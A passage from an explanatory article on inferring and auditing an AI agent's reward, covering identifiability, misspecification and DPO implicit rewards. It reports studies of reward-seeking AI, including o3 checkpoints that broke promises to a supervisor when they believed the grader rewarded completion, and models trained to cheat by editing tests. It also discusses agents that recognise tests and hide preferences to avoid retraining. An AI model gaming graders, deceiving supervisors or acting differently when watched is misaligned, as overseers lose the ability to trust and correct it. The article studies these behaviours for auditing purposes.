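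If the task is to predict the switching rate as accurately as possible, the robust answer is the middle of the interval, 74%, which can't be wrong by more than 14 percentage points. Lazzati and Metelli call this maximum error the uninformativeness of the data for the task. With rewards between −3 and 3, the maximum error rises to 41 points. Without any restriction on the rewards, the robust prediction is 50% and the error could be almost 50 points, so the old choices would not help predict the switching rate.

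The same rule can guide a decision about safeguards. Suppose each attempt to switch does 10 units of damage on average, and blocking the action means a loss of 7 units per decision. Allowing it would mean an average loss of between 6 and 8.8 units. Blocking is the robust choice because it loses at most 1 unit more than allowing the action, while allowing it could lose up to 1.8 units more than blocking.

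This rule suits an auditor who has no basis for assigning probabilities to the rewards in the set. It can be very cautious, because one extreme and implausible reward can determine the choice. An auditor with good reasons to consider that reward unlikely would do better to use them, either to restrict the set further or to assign probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the robust choice, though the best available, may still have an unacceptable worst-case loss, in which case the auditor needs more evidence about the reward or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

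## Experiments that separate rival objectives

The reward stays ambiguous when all the evidence about it comes from one environment. An auditor can copy the agent's program and run the copies in other environments designed to resolve the ambiguity, whereas economists can rarely move the same people into a second environment.

### One reward in two environments

The agent that moves between A and B, with γ = 0.9, chooses to switch 80% of the time in A and 50% in B. The auditor can't tell from these choices which state it values more. The auditor now breaks the switch in A, so both actions there leave the agent in A. Suppose the agent then chooses to switch 40% of the time in A and 2% in B.

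Write V for the original values and W for the values in the altered environment. Each action has the same reward in both, so the two expressions in each row must be equal:

| State and action | Reward from the original choices | Reward from the new choices |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1V(A) + log 0.2 | 0.1W(A) + log 0.6 |
| A, switch | V(A) − 0.9V(B) + log 0.8 | 0.1W(A) + log 0.4 |
| B, stay | 0.1V(B) + log 0.5 | 0.1W(B) + log 0.98 |
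| B, switch | V(B) − 0.9V(A) + log 0.5 | W(B) − 0.9W(A) + log 0.02 |

Subtracting the first row from the second removes W(A) and leaves

0.9(V(A) − V(B)) + log(0.8/0.2) = log(0.4/0.6),

so B was worth about 2 more than A. The rows for B provide a check, because given the new rates in A they can hold only if the agent leaves B about 2% of the time. At any other rate, no single reward would explain both sets of choices.

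Adding 10 to all four values raises every reward by 1 and changes no choice, so this experiment determines the reward only up to an additive constant.

With X states and K actions, there are KX equations in 2X unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the equations leave only that constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses this condition as a rank test. For each action, put the matrix I − γPₐ beside −(I − γ′Pₐ′), where the primes mark the second environment, and stack the results for all actions. The experiment succeeds exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2X − 1, which is 3 in the example. The matrix contains no choice probabilities, so an auditor can check a planned experiment before running it.

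*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. The experiment fails if some potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same reward after shaping.

A second discount factor can replace the second environment. If B was worth 2 more than A to the two-state agent, making the agent myopic would change its switching rates to 40% in A and 86% in B. If the states were equally valuable, the rates would stay at 80% and 50%. Cao and colleagues ran a larger version with ten states, five actions and random transitions. The rewards they fitted to a single policy with γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but were far from the true rewards. Adding a policy with γ = 0.25 reduced the errors by about a factor of ten.

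Two discount factors are enough only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. This is the same condition needed to recover a state-only reward from a single policy, so a language model that only writes text doesn't meet it.

An experiment can pass the rank test and still be impractical. Suppose the switch in A fails only 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, but if B is worth 2 more, the agent's switching rate in A falls only from 80% to 79.87%. Detecting that drop at two standard errors would take about 400,000 decisions in A, even if the auditor knew the original rate exactly. Large changes to the environment are much more informative. An auditor who only has estimates of the transition probabilities also needs a margin for error, since a matrix built from estimates can pass the test when the true one would fail.

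### What further environments can't show

If two environments leave some ambiguity, a third may remove it. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no number of environments is enough when part of the state evolves independently of what the agent does. An agent rewarded for sunny weather behaves exactly like one that isn't if neither can affect the weather. Similarly, a trading program's objective might favor rising share prices, but its choices can't reveal this as long as its trades are too small to move the market. The preference would start to affect its choices if the program gained influence over prices, and an experiment would have to give it that influence to detect the preference.

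Such gaps don't always prevent prediction. The researchers observed a simulated agent crossing a grid under several wind patterns. After four patterns, more would have added no information. The reward was still ambiguous, but training on a reward that fitted all four produced the right policy for a new wind pattern.

They also show that, in general, rewards that fit the observed environments predict behaviour in a new one exactly when we would learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent there. Checking this takes another rank calculation on the transition probabilities, so an auditor who can describe the deployment environment could work out in advance whether a set of tests would cover it.

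Restricting the form of the reward can also make it recoverable when the environments alone do not. In a simulated model of a firm's investment decisions, with 400 states and productivity shocks outside the firm's control, the matrix for two environments had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment) made it possible to recover the reward exactly, including its additive constant.

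### Choosing the environments

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most research has inferred rewards from behaviour in a single fixed environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) instead let the observer design a sequence of environments, choosing each one after seeing what the agent did in the last. They study an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state.

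If the observer can set the transitions freely, the method compares states in knockout rounds and then offers the agent a series of bets. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

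In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to either the worst state or the best. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, its current state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best. The observer finds this point of indifference by adjusting the odds in successive environments, each time halving the interval that could contain it. For 1,000 states, finding the best and worst takes about ten environments each, and measuring the other states' rewards to within 1% of the range takes about seven more.

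The result determines the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is the most anyone can learn from an ordinary agent's choices. It assumes the agent isn't indifferent to everything, since a reward of zero fits any choices an ordinary agent makes.

Few auditors could rearrange an environment freely. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions, then repeating. They prove this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their tests, the observer could build walls in a 10-by-10 maze where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was off by more than 5 on some square's reward.

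*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) extends active choice to situations where the other party's behaviour is part of the environment. In one example, a ranger tries to learn what a poacher wants. If the ranger always patrols a site on half the days, he can learn only the poacher's average payoff from going there. Varying the patrols can separate the value of the animals from the fear of being caught. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching a fixed pair of strategies can leave the ranger with a poor plan, however long the record is. With their method of choosing patrols, the loss from planning on the estimated reward shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

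### Agents that don't replan

All these methods assume that the agent knows how its new environment works and finds the best policy for it. A trained network may do neither. Rawat and Rust describe Q-learning, a standard training method that updates the action value Q(s,a) after each step, moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted best value in the next state. The transition probabilities affect Q only through the states that followed in training. Once training stops, the numbers in the network stay fixed, so they aren't corrected if the environment changes.

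The table shows how three agents would respond to the broken switch in A. All three have the reward that made B worth 2 more.

| Agent | Switches in A | Switches in B | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans fully | 40% | 2% | B was worth 2 more than A |
| Looks one step ahead, using its old state values | 40% | 50% | No reward fits |
| Follows a fixed policy | 80% | 50% | A and B were equally valuable |

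The fixed policy produces the most dangerous result, because the equations have a solution that fits perfectly but is wrong. Testing more environments would not expose the error, because a fixed policy always matches an agent that optimizes the log-probability reward. An auditor relying on the theorems would report that the agent likes switching in A, when it actually learned to switch because switching led to B.

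An auditor can check for replanning without knowing the reward, by testing a prediction shared by all the rewards that fit. For example, if the two-state agent replans, it should switch from A to B 64% of the time once it can no longer leave B. If it knows about the change and still switches 80% of the time, it is not replanning. Failing this check is good evidence that the method doesn't apply, though an agent that passes may still not replan in other environments.

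A program that plans at run time, such as a chess engine searching through possible moves, comes closest to the theory, but it still has to be given the new rules. If it plans with the old ones, the auditor's equations should use the transition probabilities the program plans with, which may be hard to determine. A network trained on many environments can also respond correctly to some changes. If it has learned to find its way through thousands of mazes with visible walls, a new arrangement of walls is similar to what it saw in training. Amin and Singh's maze experiments would suit such an agent better than one trained in a single maze.

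Retraining the agent in each environment makes the theorems apply if training goes well, and it is usually the only way to change the discount factor. But the developer has to supply the reward for retraining, so the experiment would recover that reward instead of the one implied by the original agent's values. That could help an outside auditor who sees only the retrained agents, but it would not show whether the deployed agent had learned something else.

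Experiments on a fixed policy are still worth running even if they don't determine a reward function, because they show directly what the agent does, as the CoinRun tests did.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

During training, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. Identifying the model's whole reward function may be less pressing than finding out whether its objective is to satisfy the grader or to do what its developers intend. Both objectives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

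Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the grader's preferences influence the model more than users' preferences do.

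Giving the two parties opposite preferences proved essential. In early trials, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models inferred the other parties' preferences from those beliefs. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership did too.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, except with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

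They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. They tested three pairs of coding styles on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

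A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
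|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a task where it had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned cheating, which suggests the models had learned a general habit of pleasing the grader.

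This method doesn't require the model to solve a Bellman equation, so it avoids much of the frozen-network problem, but it reveals less than a reward function would. Suppose the log odds of breaking a promise start at a baseline, rise by g if the grader rewards completion, and fall by g if it rewards honesty. Suppose the leadership's preference has the same kind of effect, with size d. When the grader and the leadership favor opposite things, reversing both preferences changes the log odds by 2(g − d). This change is 4.2 for the late checkpoint, so g exceeds d by 2.1. For the early checkpoint, g exceeds d by only about 0.4. The experiment can't determine g and d separately, so a late model that gave no weight to the leadership's preferences would look the same as one that gave them a lot of weight but gave the grader's even more.

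Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents could have changed the model in ways they didn't measure. Some documents may also have been more convincing than others, which could exaggerate one party's influence, but that wouldn't easily explain why the grader's influence grew between checkpoints. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better and concluded that this didn't adequately explain the trend. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because a model may recall a belief when asked and still fail to use it during a task.

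### Agents that recognize the test

Højmark and colleagues used documents partly because a capable model may see through a preference stated in its instructions. In simpler tests, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An auditor who looked only at its choice would have counted it as loyal to users, when it was trying to please the grader. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed the leadership instead. The researchers found no clear signs that models doubted the beliefs they had learned from documents, but are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

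If an agent can recognize a test, the identification theorems may not be enough to recover its objective, because it might have different rewards in tests and in deployment. For such an agent, signs of a test are part of the state, so experiments reveal only the rewards in states that include those signs. Adding more test environments would not reveal its rewards in deployment.

Alternatively, the agent might have the same reward everywhere but expect its actions to have different consequences in a test. If the two-state agent believed that its developers would retrain it for switching to B during a test, it might stay in A even though it values B highly. An auditor who left retraining out of the transition probabilities would conclude that B was worth little. The equations could still have a solution, so a good fit would not show that this conclusion was correct.

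An auditor can compare the agent's choice probabilities in a test with those recorded in a deployment state that the auditor considers identical. If the probabilities differ, the agent is responding to something the auditor has left out of the state. Matching probabilities are weaker evidence that nothing was left out, since the agent might behave differently only in situations too rare to appear in the deployment log.

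## Agents that do not optimize as the model assumes

To recover a reward from behaviour, an auditor needs a behaviour model, which is a rule for how the agent turns rewards into choices. So far that rule has usually been the soft Bellman equation. An agent that plans badly or misunderstands its situation doesn't follow this equation, but solving it for a reward will usually return one anyway.

### Separating the reward from the planner

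In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever procedure turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts.

When the agent's planner is unknown, every reward is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The same problem arises with less extreme planners. The table shows five explanations for why a depot manager always replaces worn engines.

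| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest long-run value | −8 for replacing, 0 for keeping, 11 for running a new engine |
| Picks the action with the lowest long-run value | 8 for replacing, 0 for keeping, −11 for running a new engine |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the manager does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the manager does, 0 for anything else |
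| Ignores the reward and always replaces | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The third pair is a deterministic counterpart of the log-probability reward. The second is more disturbing, because under it the manager wants the exact opposite of what we supposed and fails completely to get it.

Potential shaping preserves which policies are best, but here even the sign of the reward is unknown. Further experiments can't determine it, because a soft agent that maximizes r and an agent that minimizes −r in the same way will respond identically to any new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy adopted by an assistant trying to serve such an agent, there is some reward under which the assistant's loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

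### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a pair fits the policy, running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions, so the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a pair and its negative are about equally simple.

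Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment on anchoring bias, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A realistic human planner would have to specify the strength of this bias for every product, along with many other biases. People also disagree about which choices are rational.

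A good objection to the conjecture is that a planner and a reward might be the shortest way to write the policy down, even though they contain more information than the policy. If people choose by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour could contain those goals, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as likely. But changing the programming language can alter program lengths by more than ten bits, so such a small advantage is weak evidence.

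The argument may also rule out too much, since a similar one would count against using simplicity in physics. Someone could describe the universe as a set of initial conditions that already contains its whole history, plus laws that do nothing, and few physicists would give up on simplicity because of that. But physicists have good reason to think the universe follows laws. It is less clear that a person or a neural network contains a separate reward that a correct explanation would have to match.

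Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of biases might be enough for an algorithm to interpret the rest of what people have written about preferences. He also describes a pessimistic case in which biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work, since anchoring bias, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste.

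In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. An auditor could similarly compare a language model's actions with how it judges the same actions when others take them. But those judgements are also behaviour shaped by training, so the auditor would still have to decide whether the judgements or the actions better reflect the model's preferences.

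Developers sometimes write an agent's planner themselves, so auditors can read how it chooses actions. For example, a chess engine's code shows that it searches for the highest-scoring move, which settles the sign of its reward. If training produced the whole agent, its weights show what it computes, but no label identifies one of those computations as the reward.

### Which errors are tolerable

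In practice, an auditor assumes a planner and hopes it is close enough to the agent's real one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close it has to be. They require the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

An error in τ is harmless by both standards because, apart from potential shaping, it only rescales the recovered rewards.

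Errors about the form of the randomness are more serious. Skalse and Abate consider a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q comes from the ordinary Bellman equation without an entropy bonus. An auditor who assumes this model will find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward for any agent that gives every action some probability and takes its best actions most often. An agent that takes its best action 60% of the time, however much is at stake, meets this condition.

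The soft model is less robust when the agent does not optimize as assumed. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent goes to B 55% of the time and to C 45%, because B is slightly better. It chooses evenly between two actions in B and takes one action 99% of the time in C. All paths then lead to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the log-probability reward gives a best return of −1.22 through B and −0.81 through C, up to the point where the paths meet. An auditor who assumed a soft agent would therefore conclude that C was better. A soft agent would value being able to randomize in B, so the auditor attributes too little of B's appeal to the reward.

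Assuming that the agent is perfectly optimal is even worse. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no errors, even by the weaker standard.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors in either can give a reward with very different optimal policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the agent's actions affect what happens next, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed under any error in γ or the transition probabilities, however small.

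For example, suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or through a stopover. Suppose we add 0.99x to the reward for going to the stopover and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. If γ is 0.99, the two changes cancel and the agent behaves as before. If γ is 0.98, the route through the stopover gains 0.01x. The gain is only 0.1 when x is 10, but it is 10 when x is 1,000, which could outweigh everything else.

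This worst case requires large rewards that almost cancel. If the developer clipped training rewards to between −1 and 1, x could be at most about 2 here and the error at most 0.02, though such errors can add up over longer routes. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

The example for transitions uses a grid where the agent may slip. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the slipping agent's choices are the same under either reward. On a grid without slipping, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An auditor who didn't know about the slipping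 could therefore get the direction of the agent's preference wrong.

Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the measured choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking. When two actions lead to the same state, a soft agent with τ = 1 takes the first 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the second's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. An auditor would need about 160,000 decisions to put 50.25% two standard errors above an even split. Ruling out small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping. Strong preferences between actions with the same consequences are much safer to infer.

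### False beliefs that look like preferences

The relevant transition probabilities are the ones the agent plans with, which may differ from the true ones. Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct. Without that assumption, a false belief can look like an unusual preference.

Suppose the depot manager wrongly believes that half of all replacement engines arrive already worn. The rewards are the usual −8 for replacing an engine, 0 for keeping it and 11 for running a new one, and τ is 1. The manager replaces worn engines about 4% of the time, compared with 70% under the correct belief that replacements arrive new. An auditor who knows the rewards for keeping and running, but assumes the manager holds the correct belief, would compute a reward of −12.9 for replacing an engine. That is 4.9 below the true reward, so the manager would seem to dislike replacing engines more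 than is actually the case.

In general, an auditor who has the agent's values right but assumes that its beliefs are correct recovers

r(s,a) + γ(expected V(s') under the agent's beliefs − expected V(s') in reality).

An action looks more rewarding than it is if the agent overestimates the value of what follows, and less rewarding if the agent underestimates that value. A coding agent that deletes files because it believes a backup exists would seem not to care about losing data.

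An auditor can test this explanation by correcting the belief. If the manager starts replacing engines 70% of the time after seeing delivery records, the problem was a false belief. A manager who already knew the engines were new and actually disliked replacing them would learn nothing from the records and wouldn't change. A lack of change isn't conclusive, though, because the manager may have failed to understand the records or act on them.

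An agent's ignorance of an option can be just as misleading. An agent that doesn't know it can ask for help looks as though it dislikes asking. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that errors about which options an agent is choosing from can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Does training create an objective?

So far, we have assumed that the agent has a reward, which the auditor might get wrong. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent on a reward doesn't generally make the agent pursue it. Turner argues against the idea that a trained agent will be a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

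The argument starts from how the training algorithm uses reward: when an agent gets a reward, the algorithm makes it more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a desire for button presses as such.

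Turner argues that selecting agents for earning a lot of reward doesn't specifically favour agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that consciously pursue that goal. Turner also argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't show that trained agents will seek reward, because a real agent can't try every action in every situation.

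Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. In the essay, he also allows that agents may come to care about reward as a secondary aim, and says he doesn't analyse how pretraining a language model would affect his conclusions. That gap is important because pretraining may already have taught a model what a grader is and what it tends to score highly. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later checkpoints of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, which is evidence that training can strengthen a tendency to please the grader. The experiments don't show that the models would choose reward over doing the task in Turner's sense, but they make it hard to dismiss reward-seeking on theoretical grounds.

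If Turner is right, an auditor who reads the reward code learns what shaped the agent but may learn little about what it now pursues. The agent could be a collection of habits, each tied to particular situations. Its policy would still fit some reward, but that reward might be useless for predicting how the agent responds to a change, as with the frozen networks discussed earlier. An auditor would do better to look for the situations that trigger each habit.

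### Motivation in a model-based agent

Steven Byrnes, whom Turner credits with pointing out part of the same mistake, considers a different design, a model-based agent that learns to predict the world, uses those predictions to imagine plans, and picks a plan by scoring it with a learned value function. Byrnes thinks the value function carries the agent's motivation because it determines which plan the agent picks. The reward only trains the value function, and may do so imperfectly.

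The reward function and the value function also take different inputs. The reward might depend on a button press or a test result, while the value function scores concepts in the agent's model of the world. It could assign a high value to "differentiate both sides of the equation", an idea that appears nowhere in the reward code. Two plans that look identical on camera could have different values if the agent understands them differently.

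A value function is correct if it satisfies the Bellman equation for the training reward. Even a correct value function differs from the reward, so a difference in inputs doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

This view makes the value network much more important to an audit than Turner's does. The one-to-one map between Q and rewards still applies, but the auditor has to use the agent's own states and predicted transitions. The recovered reward might then be a number attached to a pattern of activity inside the network, and the auditor would have to work out what that pattern represents. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, its value function may change, so the recovered reward can go out of date.

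### Testing whether a recovered reward explains anything

Every policy has some reward that fits it, so an auditor needs evidence that a recovered reward does more than redescribe the agent's behaviour. The most direct evidence is that the reward correctly predicts behaviour in situations the auditor didn't use to find it. These situations have to differ from the original environment in the right way, because the log-probability reward already predicts behaviour perfectly in that environment. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume people are rational so they can make predictions about new conditions.

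Suppose an auditor computes from the two-state agent's value network that B is worth 2 more than A, and then breaks the switch in A. As in the earlier experiment, the recovered reward predicts that the agent will switch in 40% of its decisions in A, while a fixed policy predicts 80%. If the agent switches in 41 of 100 decisions, that result is more than 10¹⁵ times as likely under the recovered reward as under the fixed policy. The auditor must make the prediction before seeing the result, because a reward fitted afterwards could match almost any switching rate in A.

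A successful prediction supports the reward r and the planner together. A planner that minimizes −r would have made the same prediction, so the auditor still needs a reason to believe that the agent is maximizing r.

Compactness is another sign that a reward captures something real. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. A policy over 1,000 states with four actions has 3,000 independent probabilities, and the log-probability reward needs as many numbers. A reward with only five adjustable weights would fail to reproduce almost any arbitrary policy, so if it reproduces the agent's whole policy, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

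A reward's length should be compared with that of the shortest description of the policy itself. The CoinRun agent's behaviour can be described in two words, "move right", so a compact reward for it would be unimpressive. Compactness also doesn't help to choose between a planner-reward pair and the same pair with both parts negated.

An auditor can also check whether different methods recover the same reward. Agreement means little if the methods share the assumption in doubt. For example, two methods that use the same choice probabilities, discount factor and anchor will agree even if the anchor is wrong. A match between a reward computed from the value network and one inferred from the agent's choices in two environments would be more persuasive. The CoinRun agent would probably fail this check, because its policy didn't follow its value network.

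The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. Skalse and Abate's distance does this by removing potential shaping and scale before comparing rewards. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a distance near zero is unlikely to be a coincidence. The distance applies only to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor, so rewards that are close in training may be far apart in deployment.

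A network with random weights makes a useful control. The auditor's methods will recover a reward for that network too, and if that reward passes the same tests, the tests are too weak.

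## Training methods that leave the reward implicit

Developers often train language models on human preferences in two stages. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces an explicit reward model that an auditor can ask for.

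Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model directly on preference comparisons. The method is simpler than RLHF, takes less compute, and worked at least as well in their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it produces no reward model, so an auditor has to compute the reward from the language models from before and after preference training.

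### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective. For each prompt x, the developer wants a policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over the responses y that π writes. The reference model π_ref is the language model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's responses, and measures how far π has moved from the reference model. A larger β makes moving away more costly.

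The best policy turns out to be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

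This is the soft agent's rule for a single-step decision. The whole response is the action, β corresponds to τ, β log π_ref is a known term added to the reward, and β log Z(x) is the value of the prompt.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. DPO avoids it by using only comparisons. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels and the probability becomes

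σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

Every number in this expression can be calculated from the two language models, π and π_ref. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref).

If training doubles a response's probability and β is 0.1, the response's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the probability of a competing response stays the same, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first response only 51.7% of the time. For a predicted preference of 75%, training has to raise the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A 100-token response could gain that much if each token's probability rose by only about 12%.

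### What whole responses reveal

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. They also prove that DPO can represent every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to such an addition. Given β and the reference model, the reward for whole responses is therefore identified up to one unknown number per prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding a function of the prompt is the one-step case of potential shaping. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same formula, with the same ambiguity, for image generators.

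Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.059 and −0.161. The first reward is higher by 0.22, but the original rewards could have been 0.22 and 0, or 5.22 and 5. The implicit reward is normalized so that Z(x) equals 1, which gives every prompt a value of zero. An auditor therefore can't use implicit rewards to tell whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

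The missing prompt terms hardly matter in a single exchange, because the model can't choose its prompt. In a longer conversation, each new prompt includes the model's earlier responses and the user's reactions to them. A model that planned ahead could steer users towards conversations that it valued more. The prompt terms would show which conversations those were, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine these terms.

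Differences in implicit reward between responses to the same prompt are comparable across prompts, because the prompt term cancels. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use this to select training data. They compute the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected response for every pair in a dataset, then train new models only on the pairs with the smallest gaps, which they consider the hardest. Training on the selected 10% of the data matched or beat training on the full dataset in over two thirds of cases.

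### Every model is optimal for its own implicit reward

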